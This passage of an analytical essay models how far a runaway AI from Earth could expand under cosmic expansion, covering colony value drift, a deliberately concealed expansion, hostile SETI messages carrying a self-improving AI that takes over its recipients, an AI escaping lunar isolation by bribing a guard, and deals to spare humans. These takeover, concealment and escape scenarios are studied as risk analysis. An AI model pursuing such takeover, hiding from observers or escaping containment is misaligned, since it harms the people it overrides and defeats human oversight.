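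The limit matters most to an AI that cares only about its home region and wants distant galaxies just for computing power and defence. Olson argues that a colony too far away to signal home would be worth nothing to it, because the colony could not send back results, warnings or matter. Nor could the colony protect home by blocking rivals, since any rival passing through after the colony's founding would also be too late to reach home. Such an AI would have reason to stop at vD/(1 + v), giving up as much as seven-eighths of the volume it could have reached.

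### Gathering matter before isolation

An AI that wanted as much matter as possible in one place could bring it closer before the era of isolation. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) imagines a civilization that spreads outwards and surrounds each star it reaches with solar collectors. It then uses each star's light to propel that star towards the civilization's centre, where gravity would keep the stars together.

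The calculation starts by assuming that all the energy a star gives off becomes energy of motion. For a star of mass M and luminosity L, the speed after a time Δt is then

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\Delta t}{M}}$$

The Sun would reach 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. A star twice as heavy would reach 3.4%, but it shines for less than 2 billion years, so it would usually burn out on the way. A star with a fifth of the Sun's mass shines for more than 500 billion years, but it is so dim that it would reach only about 0.2% after a billion years. Expansion would carry many such stars out of range. The best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass.

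If neither the civilization nor its stars travelled faster than 10% of the speed of light, it could collect stars in this range from about 160 million light-years away. With a 1% limit, it could collect them from about 65 million light-years away. Hooper estimates that with the 10% limit, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise.

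How to propel the stars is an open question that Hooper leaves to the advanced civilization. A mirror that reflected all the Sun's light in one direction would accelerate the Sun to only about 20 kilometres a second in a billion years. Much higher speeds would require throwing matter backwards, either from the star itself or from another one. Even an ideal rocket with a fixed exhaust speed turns at most about 65% of its energy into motion of the payload, and to reach that efficiency it must throw away about four-fifths of its starting mass. It is therefore generous to assume that all of a star's energy goes into moving it.

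*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (Loeb, 2018) credits an earlier version of the idea to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who emailed Loeb in 2011 to suggest a "cosmic engineering" project that would gather matter until its own gravity held it together. Loeb thinks it would be easier to move to a galaxy cluster, where gravity has already gathered the matter. The Virgo cluster holds about as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways, and the Coma cluster, also massive, is about 300 million light-years away. A ship travelling at a little over 1% of the speed of light could cover 100 million light-years in less than the present age of the universe. Loeb also objects that no known technology can move stars, that stars like the Sun last only about 10 billion years, and that smaller ones are too weak to move themselves far enough in time. The last two objections are weaker than they look, since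 Hooper already allowed for lifetimes and brightness and still found a useful range of stars between the extremes.

Readers of Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival* (2024) raised two further objections. One was that the stars would leave their galaxies' dark matter behind, so the new cluster would be too light to hold together. This seems wrong if Hooper's estimate is right, because several thousand times the Local Group's present stars would far outweigh all the dark matter it has now. The other was that settling a distant galaxy would take much less energy than bringing its stars home. That is a good objection if the AI wants to use as much matter as possible, but not if it needs the matter in one place.

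Sandberg and colleagues calculated the most matter that any such project could collect. In their model, colonies turn part of the local matter into energy and use it to propel the rest inwards, with exhaust leaving at the speed of light. The farther away the matter is, the faster it has to move to overcome expansion, and the more of it the colonies have to use as fuel. Colonizers also have to reach the matter before they can send it back, so even if they travel at the speed of light, nothing beyond about 8.2 billion light-years is worth sending. An ideal project would collect about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster, or 7.7% of all the mass within reach. If dark matter and thin gas could not serve as fuel, the yield would fall about a hundredfold.

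These projects would let the AI hold more matter in one place without extending its reach. Hooper's sphere contains about a millionth of the affectable universe, or roughly 20,000 galaxies, and the front would already have passed through it. The front builds its probes from whatever it finds at each stop, so sending stars home would not speed it up. Moving the stars would also use up some of their mass as propellant.

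### What happens to copies that cannot talk?

Most of a fast-growing domain would consist of colonies that could never send a message back to the home galaxy, so they could not share discoveries with it, settle disputes with it or ask it how to interpret an instruction. Ord warns that over such spans a civilization's values could drift until something very different had taken its place. The same could happen to an AI, particularly if its front advanced in short hops and dozens of generations of copying separated each colony from the original.

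Accidental copying errors are the easiest source of drift to prevent. Each copy can carry a check value, a number calculated from its entire contents, and be designed not to run if the contents and check value don't match. With a 256-bit check value, a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed. If every star in the affectable universe (at most about 10²³ stars) had a copy, and each copy suffered a trillion random errors, the chance of even one going unnoticed would still be about 1 in 10⁴². Sandberg and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can also correct stored data to any desired accuracy. Each correction uses some energy, but errors become rare if a memory uses heavy components and stays cold.

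Communication may also matter less to identical copies than to human settlers. Each copy could work out what the others would do, and they could follow a plan they had all carried from the start. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before launch could remain in force even after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions partly enforce themselves.

Colonies with perfect copies of a goal may still come to pursue different things. Suppose the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and two colonies each invent a better fastener that the original instructions do not mention. One colony counts it as a paperclip and the other does not, even though their instructions are still identical and every check value matches. An AI that keeps learning also changes the system that interprets its goal, while one that stops learning may fail when it meets something new. The learning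 AI could keep an unchanged copy of its original self to approve every revision, but that copy might misjudge a much more capable successor. Error-checking therefore gives strong reason to think the text of the goals could survive, but weaker reason to think they would keep their meaning.

Drift would be most dangerous to the AI in colonies still close enough to fight. Colonies founded beyond the signalling limit could never attack home, because nothing they sent would arrive. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a civilization worried about invasion might welcome the growing gaps for this reason. An AI that feared its own descendants would have reason to watch its neighbours closely, but little reason to hold back its most distant probes.

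The front can keep advancing without central control. At each stop, a colony only needs some reason of its own to settle the next galaxies, and as Olson points out, that reason can change along the way. A colony that lost interest would leave a gap, but its neighbours could go around it. If each active colony sent probes to ten new galaxies, expansion could continue even if more than half of the new colonies never launched any, although detours would slow it a little. The whole front would stop only if nearly all the colonies gave up, which would be most likely if error-checking had kept them all the same. Colonies whose goals had drifted might carry on towards the horizon, past the signalling limit where a home-centred AI with perfectly preserved goals would stop.

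## Which distant civilizations are permanently safe from it?

An AI could keep spreading after its colonies lost contact with home, but it could never cross the event horizon. A civilization whose home galaxy is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away is therefore permanently safe from any AI that leaves Earth today. Whether nearer civilizations are safe depends on how fast the AI's probes travel.

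Let L be the present distance to the civilization's home galaxy, in billions of light-years, and v the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Probes that keep re-accelerating can reach L = 16.5v, and signals can reach L = 16.5. The civilization may also send out settlers, who could travel into the region the AI can reach. The table assumes the settlers travel as fast as the AI's probes.

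| What the AI could reach | Rule for L | Both at 50% of c | Both at 99% of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home galaxy, with probes | below 16.5v | below 8.25 | below 16.3 |
| The home galaxy, with signals only | 16.5v to 16.5 | 8.25 to 16.5 | 16.3 to 16.5 |
| Only the civilization's colonies | 16.5 to 16.5(1 + v) | 16.5 to 24.8 | 16.5 to 32.8 |
| Nothing that the civilization settles | above 16.5(1 + v) | above 24.8 | above 32.8 |

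If probes travel at 50% of the speed of light, only signals could reach about 17.5 billion of the 20 billion galaxies inside the horizon. At 99%, that number falls to about 600 million. These figures don't estimate how many of those galaxies have civilizations.

An AI's probes will never meet another civilization's colonies if their starting points are further apart than the sum of the two expansions' final radii (Olson 2016, *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*). If both expand at 99% of the speed of light, that sum is 32.7 billion light-years. If both expand at 50%, it is 16.5 billion, so colonies from beyond the horizon could receive the AI's signals but would never meet its probes. If the starting points are more than 33 billion light-years apart, no future contact of any kind is possible.

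If the AI captured a civilization's colony, it could not use the colony to attack a home galaxy beyond the horizon. Nothing that results from the launch, including later launches from captured territory, can reach more than 16.5 billion light-years from Earth.

These civilizations are safe only from an AI that leaves Earth now. They could still build a dangerous AI themselves, or meet one from somewhere else. An AI that started earlier could reach farther. With Ord's parameters, one that set out five billion years ago could reach galaxies up to about 22.6 billion light-years from its starting point. All these boundaries assume that dark energy stays constant.

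### How much warning would a civilization get?

A civilization within the probes' range could see light from the launch before the probes arrived. In conformal time, light takes L to get there and the front takes L/v, so the warning is

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v}-1\right)$$

For a civilization one billion light-years away and probes at 99% of c, this comes to about 10 million conformal years. Clocks there would count about 11 million ordinary years, because cosmic distances will have grown by about 7% when the light arrives. The difference is greater for more distant civilizations. In ordinary years, Ord's parameters give:

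| Present distance | Front at 50% of c | Front at 90% of c | Front at 99% of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1 billion light-years | 1.1 billion years | 120 million years | 11 million years |
| 5 billion light-years | 9.8 billion years | 840 million years | 75 million years |
| 8 billion light-years | 49 billion years | 1.9 billion years | 160 million years |
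| 15 billion light-years | never arrives | never arrives | 1.9 billion years |

The warning time grows without limit towards the edge of the probes' range. If the probes travel at 50% of the speed of light, a civilization 8 billion light-years away would have more than three times the present age of the universe to prepare.

A fast front is much closer than it looks. Ord explains that when light from the launch reaches an observer, a front moving at a fraction v of light speed has already covered that fraction of the distance, so at 99% of light speed only a hundredth of the journey remains. The observer sees the front cross the whole distance in the time it takes to finish the journey, so it appears to approach at v/(1 − v) times the speed of light. This is light speed for a front at 50% of light speed, and 99 times light speed for a front at 99%. The front always travels slower than light,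 but it follows close behind the light it gives off, so images of a very long journey arrive within a short time.

The same delays distort the front's apparent shape. Light from the near side of the domain travels a shorter distance, so observers see that side at a later stage of its growth than the far side. A spherical domain would look like an egg with its pointed end towards them. Astronomers could use this shape to work out where the expansion began, how fast it was moving and how far it had actually spread.

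Distant civilizations would first have to notice the AI's expansion. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) suggests that solar collectors around most of a galaxy's stars would dim its visible light and brighten its infrared glow. But a civilization that got its energy from tiny artificial black holes might leave the starlight unchanged. Even near the speed of light, probes would also need on the order of 100,000 years to spread through the Milky Way. That delay makes little difference to observers a billion light-years away, but it is longer than the 25,000 years Andromeda would have between seeing the first light from the expansion and the arrival of probes traveling at 99% of c.

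An AI could also hide on purpose. Ord describes an expander that settles each galaxy quietly and puts off any visible activity until the light from it can no longer overtake the front. Every other civilization would then see nothing until the probes reached its own galaxy. For a front at 99% of c, the home galaxy would have to stay inconspicuous for about 170 million years, and galaxies further out for less. At 50% of c, the wait at home would be about 12 billion years. Ord thinks a patient expander might lose little by waiting, because stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and most of the energy in their matter would remain. The AI would need some power for launches while it waited, but a few dimmed stars are much harder to spot than a dimmed galaxy. The warning times in the table are therefore upper limits.

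### Could a message do what a probe cannot?

Signals reach further than probes, so an AI could extend its domain if it could get distant civilizations to work for it. The share of the affectable universe that signals can reach but probes cannot is 1 − v³, where v is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at 90% and 3% at 99%. *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, a discussion of whether alien broadcasts threaten Earth, uses the same geometry. A captured civilization could also launch its own probes. If an AI with probes at half the speed of light took over a civilization 10 billion light-years away by radio, probes from there could travel another 3.25 billion light-years. The AI's machines would then reach 13.25 billion light-years from Earth in that direction, instead of 8.25 billion.

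The idea goes back at least to the physicist Fred Hoyle's novel *A for Andromeda*, in which astronomers receive plans for a computer and a program to run on it. *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, by Alexey Turchin, gives the most detailed version (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). In this version, a bright beacon draws astronomers' attention to a weaker signal. The signal starts with simple pictures that teach the symbols for electronic parts, then uses those symbols to describe a basic computer. Next it transmits the program, a small AI capable of improving itself, along with bait such as a promise to cure disease or a warning about a common enemy. Once running, the AI takes control and turns the planet's resources into transmitters that repeat the message.

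At Turchin's suggested rate of 100 bits a second, a one-gigabyte program would take about two and a half years to send. Nobody knows whether a program that small could take over a civilization.

Turchin also argues that harmful messages could outnumber harmless ones. Humanity uses about a hundred-millionth of its resources to send messages to aliens, while a captured civilization would use most of its resources to do so. It might therefore send ten million times as many signals as one that hasn't been captured. This assumes that at least one such attack has already worked.

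In an early version of the argument, the physicist Richard Carrigan suggested that a signal might infect the computers that process it. Programmers replied that computers keep data and programs apart, and that aliens could not guess the details of human programming languages. These are good objections to a virus that works by itself, but they are weaker against Turchin's version, in which the recipients choose to build the machine.

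Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that no precaution makes a complex message completely safe. A compressed message needs a program to unpack it, and even the typesetting language that mathematicians use can run arbitrary programs. They imagine running an alien AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still offer a guard a cure for a dying daughter. They conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape. That holds only if the experiment continues and the chance does not shrink towards zero, but the guards could end the experiment at any time. Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small and encourage people to read any message they receive. According to Turchin, the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak knows of the risk but does not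 consider it serious.

*What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* estimates a 0.1–0.2% chance that a message will cause human extinction in the next thousand years, and calls this figure "highly non-robust". One of the main reasons it gives for doubt is that expansion near light speed would leave few places where a message could arrive long before the probes. Turchin agrees that hostile messages would be useless to an AI that could travel that fast, though they would matter much more to one with slow probes.

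Timing is another problem for the sender. Turchin thinks a civilization is most vulnerable between building radio telescopes and building its own advanced AI, a period that may last only a few decades. A message that left Earth today would reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away about 16 billion years from now. Any civilization there today would have passed through that stage or died out long before then. The AI would have to keep transmitting for billions of years to reach new civilizations as they appeared.

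We can only guess how such a civilization would treat a message, and Earth is our only example. The International Academy of Astronautics maintains voluntary rules for scientists who detect a signal. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft of the latest revision, under which nobody should reply before international consultations. The academy ratified the revised rules in 2026, and they encourage researchers to publish their data openly, according to *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026). Turchin, by contrast, thinks a small trusted group should keep the signal's source and full content secret, and that nobody should run any program the signal contains.

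Secrecy might not last. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) argues that governments and companies could compete over an information-rich signal, much as they now compete over AI. It adds that astronomers might at first mistake such a signal for a simple beacon and discover its content only with better observations. By then, the signal's location could be public. A commenter in *Could a single alien message destroy us* doubts that an expert committee would catch a deadly message from a far more advanced sender, since very few messages would be both sophisticated enough to kill everyone and crude enough for the committee to notice the danger.

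If signals can reach a civilization but probes cannot, it can therefore protect itself by never running or building anything it receives. That would not be enough to protect civilizations closer to Earth, because probes can reach them.

### Should Earth send a warning?

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) proposes that humanity broadcast a warning to other civilizations while it still controls its transmitters. The message would say that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and that nobody should run or build anything based on signals from Earth until they have checked who is sending them. Existing equipment, such as the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, could transmit it.

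Miller and Turchin suggest sending the warning to the Andromeda galaxy. Suppose an AI takes over Earth a year after the warning goes out, and its probes travel at 90% of c. Without the warning, the AI might capture a civilization in Andromeda by radio as soon as its message arrived. With the warning, the AI would have to send probes, and the civilization would have 280,000 years to build defences before they arrived. Light from the launch would arrive just as far ahead of the probes even without a warning, but the warning could prevent a takeover by radio and tell astronomers what to look for.

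The proposal is also meant to protect people on Earth. If other civilizations were on their guard, an AI would gain less from a takeover, so it might be slightly less inclined to attempt one. The message could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well. An AI that expected to meet them would then have a reason to spare humanity.

This deterrent looks weak. The AI could work out how unlikely it was that anyone had heard the message. Even if someone had, an AI that wanted most of the affectable universe would lose little by having to use probes in Andromeda, because a delay of a million years reduces the number of galaxies it can reach by only about 0.02%. The argument works better for an AI that is very unsure whether aliens are watching and has little to gain from harming humans.

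Readers of the proposal asked whether anyone in Andromeda could receive the signal. The former Arecibo telescope had a radar whose beam was as bright as a source radiating about 20 trillion watts in all directions. A very cold, nearly ideal receiver in Andromeda would need a dish about 250 kilometres across to receive one bit a second from that radar. At a billion light-years, the dish would need to be about 100,000 kilometres across, eight times the width of the Earth. Turchin replies that advanced civilizations may have enormous receivers. But one reader pointed out that such a civilization has probably already dealt with advanced AI, so it would hardly need the warning.

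The recipients would also have to understand the message. Miller and Turchin mention CosmicOS, an artificial language for messages to aliens, but Turchin knows of no test in which people decoded it without a guide. He now thinks it would be best to start with simple pictures. Another reader argued that only civilizations at about humanity's present stage would benefit, and that this stage may last only a couple of centuries. Miller and Turchin accept that any one message is very unlikely to help, but argue that the cost is tiny and the possible benefit enormous.

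A warning could also do harm. It might give its recipients the idea of building an AI. If humanity built a safe one, aliens might distrust everything it sent later. Some people also fear that any deliberate signal could attract an attack. Miller and Turchin answer that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so any society able to do harm probably already knows about the planet. This reply is reasonable for nearby civilizations with very good telescopes, but they could not learn from signs of life that Earth has radio transmitters and may soon have a superintelligent AI.

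The academy's revised rules would not settle whether to send the warning, because, according to Boyle, they deliberately leave out messages that are not replies. Turchin notes that the owner of a private transmitter could send it without anyone's agreement. The civilizations with most to gain would be those that the AI's signals could reach but its probes could not, because following the warning's advice could keep them safe permanently. But if probes travelled at half the speed of light, the nearest of these civilizations would be more than 8 billion light-years away, where a signal from any transmitter that humans have built would be far too faint to detect.

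## Would other civilizations stop it before the horizon does?

An AI from Earth could never get past the event horizon, but other civilizations might stop it much sooner. If some of them, or AIs they built, are already spreading through space, the AI would eventually run into them. Nobody has found any sign of such an expansion. In the best-known estimate, the nearest borders are at a tenth of the distance to the horizon or less, but in a later reworking of the same model, there may be nobody else within reach.

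### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history.

The puzzle depends on a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. To get from dead matter to a technological civilization, life has to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that the expected wait for it is much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet is habitable for a time T, and the n hard steps have expected waits a₁ to aₙ, the chance that life completes them all in order is approximately

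$$P\approx\frac{T^{\,n}}{n!\;a_1a_2\cdots a_n}$$

With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of completing them all by 64. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where life succeeds, each hard step takes the same time on average, however difficult it was, and so does the period left over at the end. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. The roughly 1.1 billion years that remain suggest four hard steps, while life's appearance within about 0.4 billion years suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

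About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If their planets can support advanced life, the extra time makes it far more likely to evolve there, and nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. Assuming advanced life takes six hard steps to evolve, humanity would be among the earliest 1% of civilizations if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, and among the earliest 11% even if none stays habitable for more than 10 billion.

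Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing a deadline for civilizations to arise. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, no others can arise independently after that, so any civilization that finds the universe empty has to appear early.

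Besides n, the model needs a birth rate and an expansion speed. Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate by assuming that today's date is a typical one for a grabby civilization to start. They infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we would usually see slower ones as patches in the sky much larger than the full Moon, and we see none.

The simulations then scatter possible starting points through space and time, delete any that an earlier civilization's front has already reached, and let the rest expand until they meet. In these simulations, grabby civilizations control 40–50% of the universe today. If humanity's descendants began expanding now, they would meet a neighbour in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

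Hanson and colleagues assume more than twice as many galaxies per unit of volume as Ord does. Their range corresponds to spheres with radii of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years, or roughly 45,000 to 13 million galaxies at Ord's density. Even the largest sphere contains less than 0.1% of the affectable universe.

Some AI safety researchers have guessed that Earth's share would be a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light-years, near the bottom of that range. At 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years, it would contain about 60,000 galaxies. Light could reach about 17 billion galaxies before the horizon stopped it, so other civilizations would leave the AI only about one in every 290,000 of those. An AI spreading at half the speed of light would reach the border in about half a billion years.

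### How two fronts meet

Conformal time makes the meeting point easy to calculate, because a front that keeps re-accelerating covers comoving distance at a constant rate. Suppose an AI from Earth and a rival start a comoving distance d apart, and both expand at a fraction v of the speed of light. If the rival has a head start of h conformal years, its front has already covered vh when the AI sets out. The two fronts split the remaining distance equally, so the AI gets only as far as

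$$x=\frac{d-vh}{2}$$

Suppose a rival civilization is a billion light-years away, and both it and the AI expand at half the speed of light. If they start at the same time, they meet halfway, at 500 million light-years. If the rival starts a billion conformal years earlier, the AI gets only 250 million light-years in that direction.

In that second case, light from the rival's launch reaches Earth just as the AI sets out. Olson found that seeing another expanding domain almost always limits one's own. If the rival is visible, h is at least d, so the AI can get no further towards it than d(1 − v)/2. That is a quarter of the way at half the speed of light, and one two-hundredth at 99%. At the higher speed, a domain that had just become visible 3 billion light-years away would stop the AI 15 million light-years from home, well short of the Virgo cluster.

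The AI would have more room in other directions, because the border is a hyperboloid, a surface that curves around whichever side started later. The table applies Olson's formulas, with Ord's parameters, to a rival 3 billion light-years away whose launch has just become visible. The galaxy counts are based on the 17 billion galaxies inside the horizon, which Ord rounds up to 20 billion.

| Speed of both fronts | Galaxies without a rival | Galaxies with the rival | Share kept |
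|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 2.1 billion | 750 million | 35% |
| 75% of c | 7.1 billion | 1.2 billion | 16% |
| 90% of c | 12.3 billion | 800 million | 6% |
| 99% of c | 16.4 billion | 100 million | 0.6% |

Better technology stops helping the latecomer once expansion speeds exceed about 75% of the speed of light, because a faster rival has also taken more territory by the time anyone sees it. The distance to the rival matters surprisingly little. Over a wide range of speeds, the space left for the latecomer differs by less than a factor of two between a rival domain just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away.

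Two visible domains could surround the AI. If both were 3 billion light-years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, they would block it in every direction at speeds above 76% of c. If they were on opposite sides of the sky, about 29% of c would be enough.

### Are there any neighbours?

The estimate that borders are close depends on the hard-steps model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether hard steps are needed to explain why humans appeared so close to the end of Earth's habitable period. It offers an alternative in which something like humans was a much more predictable result of evolution, though it does not claim to have disproved the model. The alternative would undermine the argument from our early date, but it would not make neighbours less likely, since civilizations that evolve more easily should be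 more common.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how often civilizations arise. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) consider rates from 10¹⁰ down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cubic billion light-years per billion years, and treat every power of ten in that range as equally plausible before looking at any evidence. At rates below about 10⁻⁶ in these units, we would probably be alone in the affectable universe. Those rates cover about 85% of the powers of ten considered, though that figure depends on the limits chosen for the range.

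Humanity's existence is evidence about the rate, but philosophers disagree about how to use it. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers of some chosen kind who actually exist. This favours theories in which their situation is typical. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour theories in which more observers in their situation exist. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a machine creates one person or a thousand, all in identical rooms. A person who wakes in one of these rooms should consider the two outcomes equally likely under self-sampling, but the larger group a thousand times more likely under self-indication.

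The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that, under the self-indication assumption, our future light cone almost certainly contains many grabby civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, it finds about an 85% chance that the light cone contains none.

The second result differs from Hanson and colleagues' because our seemingly early date has another possible explanation. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, most civilizations never get the extra time those stars would provide, so we are not especially early and no deadline is needed to explain our date. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's. Many of the supposed problems with small stars, such as planets always keeping one side facing the star, would matter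 little on a world covered by ocean. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that anyone certain that planets around small stars are habitable should expect grabby civilizations in our future light cone.

Two of the paper's example worlds show how the number of neighbours affects which limit comes first. In one, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe and expand at 80% of the speed of light. A civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of its future light cone, so neighbours would stop it almost everywhere. In the other, only about 150 arise in the same volume, and they expand at 85% of the speed of light. A civilization from Earth would get 31% of its future light cone, about half of what it could reach without rivals. At that density, a volume the size of the affectable universe would contain about seven civilizations. Neighbours are the main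 limit if it contains many more than seven, and the horizon is if it contains many fewer.

### What happens at the border?

Nothing can get past a cosmic horizon, but a runaway AI might get past another civilization by conquering, bribing or persuading it. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border. Olson assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, because self-copying machines can spread through a galaxy in much less time than they need to travel between galaxies.

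The defender would have a large advantage, because an invading probe would have to slow down in front of an opponent that already controlled the galaxy's resources. The defender might be able to destroy the probe just by scattering dust in its path. The attacker could send heavy projectiles that never slowed down, but they would wreck the galaxy instead of capturing it.

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a proposal for deterring misaligned AIs, assumes that the odds of winning a war are proportional to resources, and therefore to the cube of each side's age. An AI twice as old as its opponent would then have 8 to 1 odds of winning. This probably exaggerates the advantage of age. Both fronts reach the border at the same moment, so the galaxies on either side have been settled for about equally long. Even at the speed of light, reinforcements from the far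 side of a domain two billion light-years across would take more than two billion years to arrive.

If neither side can win without using up a lot of resources, both should prefer a deal, even if they share only a wish to avoid waste. Their border would then mostly stop either side from expanding further, though each could still trade resources for the other's services. This reasoning is weaker if one side finds a decisive weapon or cannot trust the other to keep its promises.

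The prospect of meeting other civilizations might also affect how an AI treats humans. *Mitigating the damage* suggests that civilizations should commit in advance to attacking any AI that does not share its makers' values. An AI that expected to meet such civilizations would have reason to make itself at least partly aligned. If it expected to be twice as old as its opponent, it would have a one-in-nine chance of losing under the cube rule, so it might give up as much as 11% of its resources to avoid the fight.

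However, the commitment has to be believable. A civilization that made the threat would have to spend a lot of resources to attack a well-defended AI, and nobody on Earth can send such a message far enough. According to the proposal, an AI might still guess that others would have the same idea. The proposal also extends the threat to well-aligned civilizations that refuse to join. It includes deliberately creating things that the other side hates, so it could make the universe much worse if deterrence failed.

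Aliens might also take the gentler course of compensating an AI for keeping humans alive, which *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists among several reasons why a takeover might not kill everyone. The AI would give up little by agreeing. Keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If only the horizon limited the AI, it would lose about three galaxies by waiting a year. If neighbours confined it to 250 million light-years and it expanded at half the speed of light, it would lose less than a thousandth of a galaxy by waiting that long.

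A reader of the *Notes* objects that a tiny share of the universe is still an enormous amount of matter, and that an AI which always wanted more would not give it up just because it slightly preferred humans to survive. Such an AI might still spare humans if another civilization offered it more in exchange. It would have to protect them for hundreds of millions of years before it met a buyer, then prove it had done so. The *Notes* concedes that nearly all potential buyers may have better uses for their resources, though a few willing ones could be enough. An AI that thinks it is alone within the horizon does not have this reason to spare anyone.

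### What an empty sky says about runaway AIs elsewhere

If AIs often escape control, other civilizations may have lost control of theirs long ago. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) reports that Michael Garrett of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics has suggested this could explain why astronomers have found no aliens. Advanced AI might be a "great filter", an obstacle that few civilizations survive. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, Garrett describes it as a possible barrier to becoming spacefaring.

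This works only if the AIs also disappear or don't spread. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread across thousands of galaxies would replace one visible civilization with a much larger one. Olson points out that even if most aliens didn't want to expand, a careless accident with a superintelligence could produce one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

Nobody has observed a runaway AI, so they may be extremely rare. Kipping calculates how rare they would have to be for most of the universe to remain untouched. If expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough.

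Earth is untouched by runaway AI, but this is weak evidence that most other places are too, because people could not have evolved in a region that such an AI had already taken over. Every civilization like ours arises in an untouched region, whether those regions make up nearly all of the universe or a small part of it.

The same selection effect explains why the sky might look empty even if many fronts were on their way. A fast front follows close behind its own light, so if one had started close enough and early enough for us to see it, it would usually have reached us already, and nobody would be here to look. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, works out the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth. Under the self-indication assumption, and with very little prior knowledge of how often they arise, it is

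$$1-v^3$$

where v is again the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at 90% and only 3% at 99%. An empty sky therefore counts heavily against slow, visible runaway AIs, but hardly at all against fast ones.

How much the absence of visible expanders counts as evidence also depends on how well astronomers have looked. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the maximum practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Self-indication favours the slower speed, which leaves more room for civilizations like ours to appear, and raises that person's confidence in it to 99.9%. If a search certain to find every visible expander found none, the odds would return to even. By their formula, if the search had only a 50% chance of spotting each one, finding none would reduce the confidence to about 63%. Olson and Ord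 do not estimate how complete existing searches are.

They also conclude that self-indication should make people more pessimistic about whether a civilization like ours will ever expand, and that an empty sky doesn't change this. They interpret this as a warning about human survival. But a civilization whose runaway AI spread between galaxies would count as having expanded, so the argument implies that this disaster is less likely and that catastrophes which leave nothing behind to spread are more likely.

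Runaway AIs might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing the obvious waste heat or dimmed starlight that astronomers look for, and recommends also searching for alien artefacts and fainter signs of technology. Hanson and colleagues allow that grabby civilizations might change the look of their galaxies only slightly. In that case, the empty sky would no longer be evidence that they expand quickly, and astronomers might find the edges of their domains as huge, faint circles.

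Even easily visible fronts could stay out of sight for a very long time. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's scenario with 7,000 grabby civilizations, those civilizations already control about 22% of the observable universe. But the chance that light from any of them will reach Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million, and the typical wait is 1.5 billion years.

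## Could people who flee Earth stay out of its reach?

Other civilizations might stop a runaway AI at a border, but people on Earth would be on the same side of it as the AI. They could try to leave before the AI escapes. In the long run, cosmic expansion protects refugees only if it carries them beyond the reach of anything the AI sends, which rules out every place anyone has seriously planned to settle.

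### Refuges the horizon does not protect

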